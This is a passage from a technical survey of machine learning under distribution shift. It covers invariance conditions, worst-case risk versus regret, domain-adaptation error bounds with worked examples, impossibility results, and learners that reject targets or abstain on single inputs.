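A2 implies A1 and is easier to check against a graph. A1 resembles Koyama and Yamaguchi's controllability condition, and the proof compares partner environments in the same way. The stable-blanket predictor has the same risk in e′ as in e, and no other predictor has lower risk in e′.

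In the infection example, the graph satisfies A2 because X5 is an effect of X2 but not a direct effect of Y. The only other requirement is a partner hospital with a = 0, where the scanner reading is pure noise. The stable blanket is still worst-case optimal if the family contains values of a arbitrarily close to 0 but not 0 itself.

If a stays between 1 and 2, both conditions fail. The predictor (X1 + X2 + X3 − X4)/3 has risk at most 1/3 over that range, while the stable blanket has risk 1/2. Kühne and colleagues acknowledge that A1 can fail when a family contains only bounded or soft interventions. They consider A2 plausible for sensors or questionnaires when someone can manipulate each one without affecting the others.

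The same question arises for representations that are not subsets of the features. In another of their examples, two instruments share an unknown offset δ that differs between environments. One measures the patient, X1 = δ + Y + ε1, and the other measures a blank sample, X2 = δ + ε2. Y and both noise terms are standard normal. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor is always 0 and has risk 1. Subtracting X2 from X1 cancels the offset, and the predictor (X1 − X2)/3 has risk 2/3 in every training environment. If the possible environments also include some where the first instrument has broken and outputs independent noise, the risk of (X1 − X2)/3 there is 1 + (2 + δ²)/9, so always predicting 0 has the lower worst-case risk. Training data in which the offset always shifts both instruments together cannot show whether one of them may fail alone.

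### A non-invariant pair that wins in every environment

Example 7 of Kühne and colleagues shows what can go wrong without the graphical part of A2. Suppose that half of all patients have a disease (Y = 1) and that each hospital has two testing machines. X1 is the test result, and X2 records which machine produced it. Machine 0 is always right, and machine 1 is wrong with probability p < 1/2 for every patient. Hospitals differ in how they assign patients to machines, and the assignment may depend on the disease. The graph has arrows from Y to X1, from Y to X2, from X2 to X1, and from E to X2.

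The assignment X2 is an intervened child of Y because Y affects it and the hospital can change it. The test result is a descendant of X2, so both features are forbidden and the stable blanket is empty. Its predictor gives every patient a probability of 1/2, so its Brier score is 1/4 in every hospital.

An obvious alternative is to trust the machines as far as they deserve. The predictor f outputs 0 or 1 according to the result from machine 0. For machine 1, it outputs p after a negative result and 1 − p after a positive one. It makes no error on patients tested by machine 0. On patients tested by machine 1, its squared error is p² with probability 1 − p and (1 − p)² with probability p. Its risk is therefore

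R_e(f) = P_e(X2 = 1)·[ (1 − p)·p² + p·(1 − p)² ] = P_e(X2 = 1)·p(1 − p) ≤ p(1 − p) < 1/4

For p = 0.1, the bound is 0.09. The predictor f outperforms the stable blanket in every hospital, including the worst one, and requires no information about how a hospital assigns its patients.

The pair (X1, X2) is nevertheless not invariant. With p = 0.1 and random assignment, a positive result from machine 1 means a 90% chance of disease. If a hospital sends only healthy patients to machine 1, the chance is zero. The distribution of Y given the features changes between hospitals, but f relies on the machines' error rates, which do not change. Replacing the assignment with a coin toss, as A2 requires, does not make the test result useless.

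Kühne and colleagues prove that, under squared error, any graph that violates the graphical part of A2 has some model in which another predictor beats the stable blanket in every environment. Other models with the same graph may have no such predictor. For example, if Y is a deterministic function of its parents, the stable blanket predicts Y perfectly, regardless of the rest of the graph.

### Using all the stable mechanisms

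The machine example suggests another rule, which is to use every mechanism that stays fixed across environments. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, asked whether this is the best choice in the worst case. They divide the features into mutable ones, whose mechanisms can change arbitrarily, and stable ones, whose mechanisms cannot. For any subset S′ of the stable features, they consider the predictor

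f_S′(x) = E[ Y | x_S′, do(x_M) ]

where x_M are the values of the mutable features. The notation do(x_M) means that one treats these values as if someone had set them from outside, so that the way they arose gives no information about Y. In the machine example, the predictor f is exactly this formula with the test result as the stable feature and the machine as the mutable one.

Liu and colleagues prove that using the whole stable set is optimal among these predictors if Y has no direct effect on the non-mutable features downstream of its mutable children. This is the graphical condition in A2. When it holds, the formula reduces to an ordinary conditional mean and, as Kühne and colleagues note, gives the stable-blanket predictor.

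When the condition fails, the whole stable set can have a higher worst-case risk than the empty set. Liu and colleagues give a binary example of this, but their appendix lists two different values for one of the probabilities, so the numbers are hard to check. Kühne and colleagues show the same thing with a clearer example, which has the same graph as the two machines. Let Y be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, for a patient who has got worse, stayed the same or improved. X2 is 1 if the clinic carried out a test properly and 0 otherwise. A proper test gives X1 = 0 if the patient has got worse and X1 = 1 otherwise. If the test is improper, a coin toss determines X1.

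The whole-stable-set predictor outputs 0 when the test was improper. After a proper test, it outputs −1 for X1 = 0 and 0.5 for X1 = 1, the midpoint between staying the same and improving. Suppose a clinic tests properly only the patients who have stayed the same. For them, the prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. For the other two groups, the prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1, so the risk is (0.25 + 1 + 1)/3 = 3/4. Always predicting 0 gives a risk of 2/3 in every clinic.

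| | Training clinic | Proper tests only for unchanged patients | No proper tests | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stable set | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Always 0 (stable blanket) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The worst-case figures stay the same even if clinics are free to choose whom to test properly. The wrong predictor has much lower training error. The two examples share a graph but have opposite answers because the less accurate machine is still informative about every patient, while the clinic can make the test useless for exactly the patients it would have helped with. The graph alone therefore cannot determine which invariance to use.

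Liu and colleagues compute the worst case instead. They prove that the worst environment for each f_S′ is one where the mutable features are deterministic functions of their parents, so they train a neural network to find the function that gives the highest risk. They repeat this for different subsets and keep the one with the smallest estimated worst-case risk. Subsets that carry the same information about Y need only one calculation. In an Alzheimer's disease data set with 25 stable features, this reduced the number of subsets to evaluate from more than 33 million to 25,307, and the computing time from an estimated 6.4 years to 42 hours.

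The task on that data set was to predict a score for daily functioning from brain scans and genetic data. Liu and colleagues divided the patients into seven age groups, trained on four and tested on the other three. The largest mean squared error in a test group was 0.89 for the subset they selected by estimated worst-case risk and 1.07 for the subset with the lowest validation error. This supports their selection method, but the result comes from only three random splits, and one age group had 27 patients. On synthetic data that violated the graphical condition, the two errors were closer, at 1.08 and 1.10.

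### Regret as an alternative to risk

All these results accept worst-case risk as the goal, and one can object that it is too cautious. A predictor that ignores every unstable feature can be needlessly inaccurate for people about whom little else is known. Kühne and colleagues describe a case from US credit scoring. Companies add loan applicants to a stranger's well-kept credit card account for a fee, which improves the applicants' records but not their chance of repaying. In 2007 FICO announced that its next scoring model would ignore such shared accounts. After warnings that this might break lending rules, it gave them a lower weight instead. Excluding the accounts made no significant difference to overall accuracy but clearly reduced accuracy for applicants with at most two accounts of their own.

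A related objection is that the noisiest environment can determine the worst-case risk. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose judging a predictor by its regret instead, which is also known as excess risk:

Regret_e(f) = R_e(f) − min over g in F of R_e(g)

F is the set of predictors the learner may choose from. The minimax-regret predictor is the f in F whose largest regret over the family is smallest.

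Their first example has no inputs. In one environment, Y is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its prediction for both environments.

| Prediction | Risk when Y = 0.1 | Risk for the coin toss | Worst-case risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

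Predicting 0.6 gives a lower worst-case risk than predicting 0.3. It reduces the risk on the coin toss by 0.03 but increases the risk in the other environment by 0.21. Predicting 0.3 gives the lower worst-case regret. If the learner could choose any number, the worst-case choice would be 0.5, determined by the coin toss alone, and the minimax-regret choice would be 0.3, halfway between the two means.

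The running example has the same conflict even though the variance of Y given X1 is 1 in every environment. When a ranges from 0 to 2, the invariant predictor (1, 0) minimises the worst-case risk, but the lowest attainable risk falls to 0.2 at a = 2. The table below compares (1, 0) with the predictor (0.7, 0.25), which gives the background a modest weight.

| a | Lowest attainable risk | Risk of (1, 0) | Risk of (0.7, 0.25) | Regret of (1, 0) | Regret of (0.7, 0.25) |
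|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.15 |

The largest regret of (0.7, 0.25) is about 0.15, close to the smallest that any linear predictor can achieve over this range, while the largest regret of (1, 0) is 0.8. However, the worst-case risk of (0.7, 0.25) is about 1.15, compared with 1 for (1, 0). The predictor (0.7, 0.25) has the lower risk whenever a is above roughly 0.25, so choosing (1, 0) means accepting higher risk over most of the range to reduce it over a small part.

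The two criteria do not always conflict. If a ranges from −2 to 2, (1, 0) minimises both the worst-case risk and the largest regret among linear predictors, because any weight on X2 that helps when a has one sign hurts when it has the other. If a can be any real number, any nonzero weight on X2 makes both infinite. The criteria conflict when the family of environments is lopsided, as when the background nearly always correlates with the label in the same direction and is at worst uninformative.

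#### The case for each criterion

Worst-case risk is the natural choice when the loss itself has to stay below a limit. A hospital that can tolerate one missed diagnosis in twenty gains nothing from knowing that a predictor with twice that error rate is nearly the best available. Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which regret makes what they consider the worse choice. With a small number such as 0.01 for their ε, three predictors have these risks:

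| Predictor | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 | Worst-case risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects f2, whose risk is 0.01 lower in environment 1 but 0.5 higher in environment 2. This happens because regret in environment 1 is measured against f1, which is perfect there and useless elsewhere. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen in practice when the best predictors for different environments vary greatly, perhaps because of overfitting.

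Regret is more attractive when environments differ in how predictable they are, in ways the learner cannot change. It also measures what someone loses by not knowing the environment in advance. But it requires knowing the lowest attainable risk in environments without data. In the running example, we can compute this risk from the equations, but for an unseen hospital it is unknown. If the invariance condition holds with constant variance, we can still find the invariant predictor's risk at that hospital from training data alone.

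Regret also depends on F, the set of predictors used for comparison. Agarwal and Zhang interpret IRM as minimising the pooled training risk subject to a limit on the regret in each training environment. Relative to all linear predictors, ERM's predictor (0.4, 0.4) has regrets of 0.06 at a = 1 and 0.04 at a = 2, while the invariant predictor (1, 0) has regrets of 0.5 and 0.8. ERM's predictor could therefore meet a tight limit that the invariant predictor would exceed. If F contains only predictors that use X1, the regret of (1, 0) is zero in both environments. The interpretation therefore matches the purpose of IRM only if F is restricted to predictors that use the same representation.

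Agarwal and Zhang prove a finite-sample guarantee when every test distribution is a reweighting of the training distribution, with no example's weight above B. With n training examples and a bounded, Lipschitz-continuous loss, the largest regret of their learned predictor exceeds the smallest possible value by at most a term of order B/√n. For squared error and a convex F, the term improves to order B/n. The guarantee does not extend to environments with combinations of inputs and labels that never occur in training, such as a cow on a beach when no training photograph shows one. The computing time of their method grows with n² and with the number of distributions in the family. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) studies how to compute solutions for the same objective.

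## Error bounds for one known target domain

If we know where a predictor will be used, we need to consider only its risk there. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner has labelled data from a source S and unlabelled inputs from the target T. In the running example, unlabelled data from a = −1 were enough to find the best predictor, but only for a learner who already knew the form of the equations. Without that knowledge, the learner can still ask how far the target risk may exceed the source risk. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard bound for binary classification.

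### The bound and its proof

The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. A hypothesis h labels every input 0 or 1, and the learner chooses h from a class H. R_S(h) and R_T(h) are the error rates of h in the source and the target. D_S(h, h′) is the share of source inputs on which h and h′ disagree, and D_T(h, h′) is the same share in the target.

The HΔH-divergence measures how much these disagreements can change between the two domains:

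d(S, T) = 2 · sup over h, h′ in H of | D_S(h, h′) − D_T(h, h′) |

The name refers to the set HΔH, which contains every region of inputs where two members of H disagree. The factor 2 is a convention that cancels out in the bound.

The remaining quantity is λ, the lowest joint error of any one hypothesis:

λ = min over h in H of [ R_S(h) + R_T(h) ]

Write h* for the hypothesis that attains this minimum. The bound states that for every h in H,

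R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

The proof compares h with h* in three steps.

1. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + D_T(h, h*).
2. By the definition of the divergence, D_T(h, h*) ≤ D_S(h, h*) + ½·d(S, T).
3. If h and h* disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong there. So D_S(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

Substituting each line into the one before gives R_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + R_S(h*) + R_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ. Steps 1 and 3 are forms of the triangle inequality. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh extended the argument to other loss functions in *Domain Adaptation* (2009), using a related measure called the discrepancy distance.

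The bound holds without covariate shift or any other relation between the domains, but λ is large if the labels follow unrelated rules in the source and the target. When λ and the divergence are both small, even ERM on the source data has low target error. With unlimited data, its source error is at most R_S(h*), which is at most λ, so its target error is at most 2λ + ½·d(S, T).

### Which terms the learner can estimate

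R_S(h) can be estimated from labelled source data. The divergence depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled data from both domains are enough to estimate it. One way is to mix equal numbers of source and target inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart, where the set of inputs it assigns to one domain must be a region in HΔH. If H contains the negation of each of its members and the best such classifier has error rate r, half the divergence is 1 − 2r. This is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing (r = 0.5) and 0.8 when it errs on 10% of the inputs.

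Restricting the comparison to HΔH makes estimation possible. The total variation distance, which compares the probabilities of all events, also gives a valid bound, but it cannot be estimated accurately from a finite sample for arbitrary distributions, and it includes differences that no hypothesis in H can detect.

The estimate still needs a great deal of data. With m unlabelled inputs from each domain, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues add

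4·√( (2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

to the bound, which then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the class is, and for linear classifiers with 1,600 features v is 1,601. With 5,000 inputs per domain the extra term is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million inputs from each domain.

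Finding the best linear classifier is also computationally intractable in general. A classifier that separates the domains less well makes them look more similar than they are, so this procedure underestimates the divergence, while the bound needs an overestimate.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues therefore tested whether the theory predicts the right pattern, without expecting meaningful numbers from it. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware as sources. Classifiers trained on sources that were easier to tell apart from clothing had higher error on clothing reviews, as the theory predicts. For books and DVDs, however, the estimated distance to clothing was by itself well above 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss.

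They also derived how to weight source data against a few labelled target examples. For values chosen to resemble the review data, their formula puts the best weight on the source data at zero once there are more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, however many source examples there are. Source data reduce sampling error but add a bias that more source data cannot remove.

λ is different because R_T(h*) depends on target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that a learner with enough target labels to estimate λ would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place. They ignored λ in the experiment, on the grounds that words of praise and complaint mean much the same in reviews of any product. That is a reasonable judgement about reviews, but it comes from knowing the subject and not from the unlabelled data.

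### A worked example with shape and colour

A small example shows how much λ matters. Let the label Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and give each input two binary features, shape and colour. Shape matches the label with probability 0.75 in both domains. Colour matches it with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.1 in the target. (The Colored MNIST experiments use a similar reversal.) Shape and colour are independent given the label. H contains four hypotheses: output the shape value as the label, output the colour value as the label, and the negation of each.

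Shape and colour disagree when exactly one of them matches the label. This has probability 0.75·0.1 + 0.25·0.9 = 0.3 in the source and 0.75·0.9 + 0.25·0.1 = 0.7 in the target. Replacing one feature by its negation swaps the two probabilities, and a feature always disagrees with its own negation in both domains. So the largest change is 0.4, which is half the divergence.

Shape has the lowest joint error, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so h* is shape and λ = 0.5. Colour has a joint error of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, as does its negation, and the negation of shape has 1.5. The bound is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.0 for colour and 0.25 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.15 for shape. The true target errors are 0.9 for colour and 0.25 for shape, so the bound ranks the two hypotheses in the wrong order.

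The bound is nearly exact for the colour classifier, but almost all of it is slack for the shape classifier. The shape classifier is h*, so step 1 of the proof adds no slack. Step 2 adds 0.4 for a change in colour, which the shape classifier does not use. Step 3 adds another 0.5 because it bounds the classifier's disagreement with itself, which is zero, by twice its source error.

The divergence and λ are the same for every hypothesis in H, so the bound always orders hypotheses by their source error, which produces the wrong ranking here. The bound can indicate that adaptation may fail, but minimizing it always selects the hypothesis that ERM would choose from the source data. Enlarging H to all sixteen functions of the two features would not help in this example, because half the divergence would still be 0.4 and λ would still be 0.5.

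Now suppose that in the target, colour keeps its relation to the label but shape reverses, so that shape matches the label with probability 0.25 and colour matches it with probability 0.9. The two features then disagree with probability 0.25·0.1 + 0.75·0.9 = 0.7, as before. All four combinations of shape and colour are as common as in the first target, so no method can distinguish the two targets using unlabelled data alone.

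| Target | Hypothesis | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour reverses | Colour | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Colour reverses | Shape | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| Shape reverses | Colour | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Shape reverses | Shape | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The learner sees the same source labels and target inputs in both cases, but λ is 0.5 in one and 0.2 in the other, and the better hypothesis changes. Someone who assumes the invariance condition, that shape has the same relation to the label everywhere, can choose correctly in the first case, but that assumption has to come from outside the data.

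### Guarantees under covariate shift

In both of these targets, P(Y | X) differs from that of the source. Under covariate shift, P(Y | X) stays fixed, and stronger guarantees are possible if the source covers the target well enough.

Suppose that the label is a fixed function of the input, the same in both domains, and that no input is more than w times as common in the target as in the source. The region where h errs can then be at most w times as likely in the target, so

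R_T(h) ≤ w · R_S(h)

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) uses this to show that every efficiently learnable class remains learnable after such a shift. A class is learnable if enough examples let the learner reach any desired error rate with high probability. To reach 5% error on the target domain with w = 5, the learner trains until its error on the source domain is 1%. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially in w.

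The guarantee is weak if the source error cannot be made small. If the best hypothesis in H errs on 10% of source inputs, the bound for w = 5 is 50%. The guarantee also fails when the covariate shift assumption does not hold. In the example with shape and colour, the largest ratio is 0.35/0.15, or about 2.3, which would limit the target error of the colour classifier to 0.23, but its true error is 0.9 when the relationship between colour and label reverses.

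#### Re-weighting the source data

A learner can also use the ratio of target to source probability, q(x)/p(x), to re-weight the source examples. If an input is three times as common in the target, its loss counts three times. For any function f,

E_S[ (q(X)/p(X)) · f(X) ] = E_T[ f(X) ]

so with f(x) = 1 where a predictor errs and 0 elsewhere, the weighted source error equals the target error. The ratio is usually unknown. A common way to estimate it is again to train a classifier that tells source from target inputs, because its predicted odds are an estimate of q(x)/p(x).

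In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) showed that on the order of B²/ε² labelled examples are enough to estimate the target mean of any function f with values between −1 and 1 to within a multiple of ε. This requires that the ratio of target to source density stay below about B for most target inputs and that the learner have a good estimate of it. They also gave the first such guarantee for estimating the ratio by logistic regression, when both input distributions belong to the same exponential family (normal distributions, for example). That bound on the number of examples grows like 1/ε⁸, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 256. If the source and target have no inputs in common, the target mean can't be estimated even when both distributions are known exactly, because nothing is known about f on the target inputs.

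#### Why covariate shift alone is not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that covariate shift cannot replace either a small divergence or a small λ. In a whole-number version of the paper's first construction, the source inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, all labelled 0, and the target inputs are the even numbers from 2 to 2,000, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds, since no number has two different labels. H contains the thresholds, which predict 1 below some number t and 0 from t upwards.

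Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains nearly equal shares of the odd and the even numbers, so half the divergence is only 0.001. Each domain has a threshold that classifies it perfectly, but λ is 1. Every source label is 0, so the source data give a learner no basis for predicting 1 in the target.

No algorithm can solve this problem. Consider a second target with the same even numbers, all labelled 0. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and any predictor it returns has errors on the two targets that add up to 1. The predictor is therefore wrong at least half the time on at least one of them. If the learner or the samples are random, then for at least one of the targets, the error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. More data cannot help, because neither sample contains a label for an even number.

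A small λ is also not enough without a small divergence. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and all target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold for the source is t = 0.7, which is wrong only on inputs above 0.9. If the target labels are 1, this threshold is wrong on every target input, while re-weighting the source data towards inputs above 0.9 gives t = 1, which makes no errors on the target. If the target labels are 0, t = 0.7 makes no errors on the target and t = 1 is wrong on every target input. λ is at most 0.2 in both cases.

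As described, the target with zeros violates the covariate shift assumption. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues fix this by splitting the strip into two sets of finely interleaved points, like the odd and even numbers, and giving one set to the source and the other to the target. The learner then cannot tell whether re-weighting will help or do great harm.

The difficulty can remain even if real sources overlap with their targets. If the source gives every target point only a tiny probability, the ratio w is finite but enormous, and the learner will almost never see a labelled example of those points.

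#### A dispute about bounded ratios

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, proved that adaptation can be hard even under much stronger assumptions. In their result, as Pagnoni and colleagues state it, no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source. Still, no algorithm succeeds on all such problems if the number of source and target examples together is below

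√( (1 − 2(ε + δ))·|X| ) − 2

where |X| is the number of possible inputs, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. With 60 yes-or-no features and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 830 million examples.

The hard problems divide all possible inputs at random into two equal halves, one labelled 0 and the other 1. The source contains both halves, but the target contains only one, so either "always 0" or "always 1" is perfect there. To find out which, the learner needs a target input that also occurs in the labelled source sample. A shared input becomes likely only when the sample sizes approach the square root of the number of possible inputs, as with shared birthdays in a group.

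Pagnoni and colleagues object that the source labels in this construction follow no pattern, so they are hard to learn even without shift. The theorem therefore doesn't show that shift makes a learnable problem hard. Their objection is sound, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Ben-David and Urner assume that a simple rule fits the target, whereas Pagnoni and colleagues assume that the shared labelling rule comes from a learnable class across the whole source. The older bound is consistent with both results. For a class with only the two constant rules, the divergence is 0, but each rule errs on half of the source, so λ = 0.5.

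The 2012 paper also contains a positive result. In some settings, most of the large sample can consist of unlabelled target inputs, and the learner needs only as many labelled source examples as in ordinary learning. Unlabelled inputs are often easy to collect, so some of these problems become much more practical.

### Why matching input distributions can backfire

The bound inspired many of the methods that learn a representation Z = Φ(X) with low source error and matching distributions in source and target. Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, gave a counterexample showing that these two properties together do not guarantee low target error.

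In a one-dimensional example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. The rule "1 between −0.5 and 1.5, otherwise 0" is right in both domains, so λ = 0 for any class that contains the intervals.

If the representation adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, its output Z is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, and the divergence is zero. But the source label is 1 when Z is above 0.5, and the target label is 1 when Z is below 0.5, so a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target label wrong. Without the representation, a classifier that predicts 1 for inputs above −0.5 would be wrong on only half of the target inputs.

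Matching reduced the divergence to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1. Because λ depends on the hypotheses available after the representation, a method that trains the representation can increase λ while decreasing everything it measures. Unlabelled target data do not reveal this increase.

The example with shape and colour has the same problem. Colour and shape each take their two values equally often in both domains. A method that selects for matched distributions and low source error would keep colour, which has a source error of 0.1 but a target error of 0.9 if its relationship to the label reverses.

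Some error is also unavoidable under perfect matching in Arjovsky's case, where the target has a different proportion of cows. If half of the source pictures and 90% of the target pictures show cows, a classifier that uses only Z labels the same share p of pictures "cow" in both domains. Its error is at least |p − 0.5| in the source and at least |p − 0.9| in the target, so the two errors total at least 0.4.

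### Averaging over possible targets

The bound and the impossibility theorems describe the worst problem consistent with the assumptions. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, consider this worst case too pessimistic when such problems are rare. They assume a known probability distribution over problems, each consisting of a source distribution, a target distribution and a labelling function shared by both. The learner aims for a low target error on average over these problems.

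The best learner follows from Bayes' rule. After seeing the data, it weights each labelling function that is still possible by its probability, then gives each target input the label with the most total weight. If functions with two thirds of the weight label a picture "cow", the learner predicts "cow" and has a one-third chance of being wrong.

Dong and colleagues measure the remaining difficulty by the entropy of these weights, averaged over the target inputs. They call this quantity posterior target label uncertainty, U, and it is zero if the data determine every target label. For k > 2 labels and U in bits, they prove that every learner's error rate, averaged over the labelling functions that remain possible, is at least (U − 1)/log₂(k − 1). With two labels, their lower bound contains the best learner's own error rate, so it is less useful for avoiding the calculation of that rate.

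Their examples show what the HΔH-divergence misses. In one, the source inputs lie on a vertical line segment centred at (0, 0), and the target inputs lie on an equally long segment centred at (1, c). The true classifier is a straight line through the origin and (1, c), with label 1 either above or below it. Any labelled source point other than the origin shows which side has label 1. The midpoint of the unlabelled target inputs gives c, and therefore the exact boundary.

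The target error of the best learner therefore falls to zero with enough data, but half the divergence is 1, its maximum. (Dong and colleagues define the divergence without the factor 2.) Lines with different slopes can agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target, and the divergence includes this disagreement even though the target inputs rule out all slopes but one. In another example, learning from the first domain for use in the second is easy and the reverse is hard, but the divergence is the same in both directions because its definition uses an absolute value.

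This more precise account requires the learner to know the distribution over problems beforehand. In the line example, that distribution always places the target inputs symmetrically around the true boundary. If this assumption is wrong, the learner may confidently draw the boundary in the wrong place. The guarantee is also only for an average, so it permits a high error on a particular target, which the min-max objective would not.

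### Letting the learner refuse

A learner that may decline a target does not need such a distribution. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let an algorithm examine the unlabelled target sample and either reject it or accept it and return a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
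- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. In the basic version, one function from a known class labels both domains without error, so λ = 0. The target inputs can have any distribution.

This avoids computing the divergence, which takes exponential time with all known algorithms, even for linear classifiers. For example, suppose the classifiers are linear with a boundary through the origin, and the source inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The learner first estimates the direction of the boundary from labelled data. The true boundary lies within a small angle of the estimate, so only inputs in a narrow wedge between the possible boundaries have an uncertain label. The learner then counts the target inputs in this wedge and rejects if there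 are too many. The running time is polynomial in the number of features and in 1/ε.

If the boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin, it may lie so far out that all the training labels are the same, which makes its direction impossible to find. The algorithm then checks whether few target inputs lie far out in any direction. It compares the target inputs' moments, which are averages of products of features, with those of the normal distribution. If the moments match, the algorithm can safely give every input the common label.

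Matching moments also works for decision trees and some other classes. The learner checks whether the target moments up to a certain degree are close to the source moments. If they are, it accepts, fits a polynomial to the source labels and predicts the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If two polynomials are close on the source and the moments match, they are also close on the target.

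Some classes that are learnable without shift are much harder to learn here. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that, once the number of features d is large, any such algorithm needs at least 2^(0.04·d) source or target examples for convex sets under a normal distribution and for monotone functions of binary features. This lower bound doubles with every 25 additional features.

#### What the test cannot detect

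Rejection does not remove the error bound's dependence on λ. If no hypothesis fits both domains perfectly, the moment-matching algorithm guarantees a target error of at most 32λ + ε, which is useful only when λ is well below 1/32. Better constants may be possible, but Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Their argument uses a target with the same input distribution as the source and all labels reversed. The algorithm has to accept because the inputs match, but any classifier that is accurate on the source is wrong on nearly every target input.

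In the example with shape and colour, a learner given only colour would be in this situation. Colour has the same distribution in both domains, so the test accepts, yet a classifier with 10% source error has 90% target error. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but it can't detect a change in the labels of familiar ones.

Completeness is also a weak requirement, since an algorithm may reject a target that differs only slightly from the source. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) studies algorithms that reject less readily. For the related setting with no shift between training and test data, it gives the first algorithms that must also accept when the input distribution is moderately close to the expected one.

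#### Rejecting single inputs

A learner can abstain on individual inputs instead of refusing a whole target. A cow classifier might label pictures of pastures and abstain on pictures of beaches. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the learner returns a classifier and a selector that picks which inputs to classify. The selector may reject at most a share ε of source inputs, and at most a share ε of target inputs may be both accepted and misclassified. The selector may reject every target input if the target looks nothing like the source.

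*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proved that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to reliable learning, an older problem with one-sided label noise. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that abstaining on single inputs and rejecting a whole sample are equally hard when the source inputs can have any distribution, even though abstaining on single inputs seems to require finer information.

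The construction turns an algorithm that rejects whole samples into a selector that rejects single inputs. If the algorithm accepts the target sample, the selector can accept every input. If it rejects, it has distinguished target from source using m inputs, so a single input must also provide evidence, of order 1/m, about where it came from. The construction combines many of these weak signals to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions, the original algorithm accepts and supplies a classifier. Other regions contain almost only target inputs, and there the selector abstains. The remaining regions contain almost only source inputs, so mistakes there barely affect the target error.

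Because of this equivalence, a known hardness result also applies to algorithms that reject whole samples. For linear classifiers and arbitrary source distributions, these algorithms would have to solve a problem at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (an "or" of several "and" conditions), for which no efficient algorithm was known when the paper appeared in May 2026. The hardness result holds even if all inputs are at least a certain distance from the boundary. The fast algorithms of 2023 therefore depend on their assumptions about the source, such as normally distributed inputs.

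Klivans, Patel and colleagues also showed how to avoid the obstacle for linear classifiers. If the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the target, it can abstain on individual inputs efficiently, whatever the source and target distributions are. Requesting labels this way is possible when an expert or a simulator can label artificial inputs, but not when labels come only from past records.

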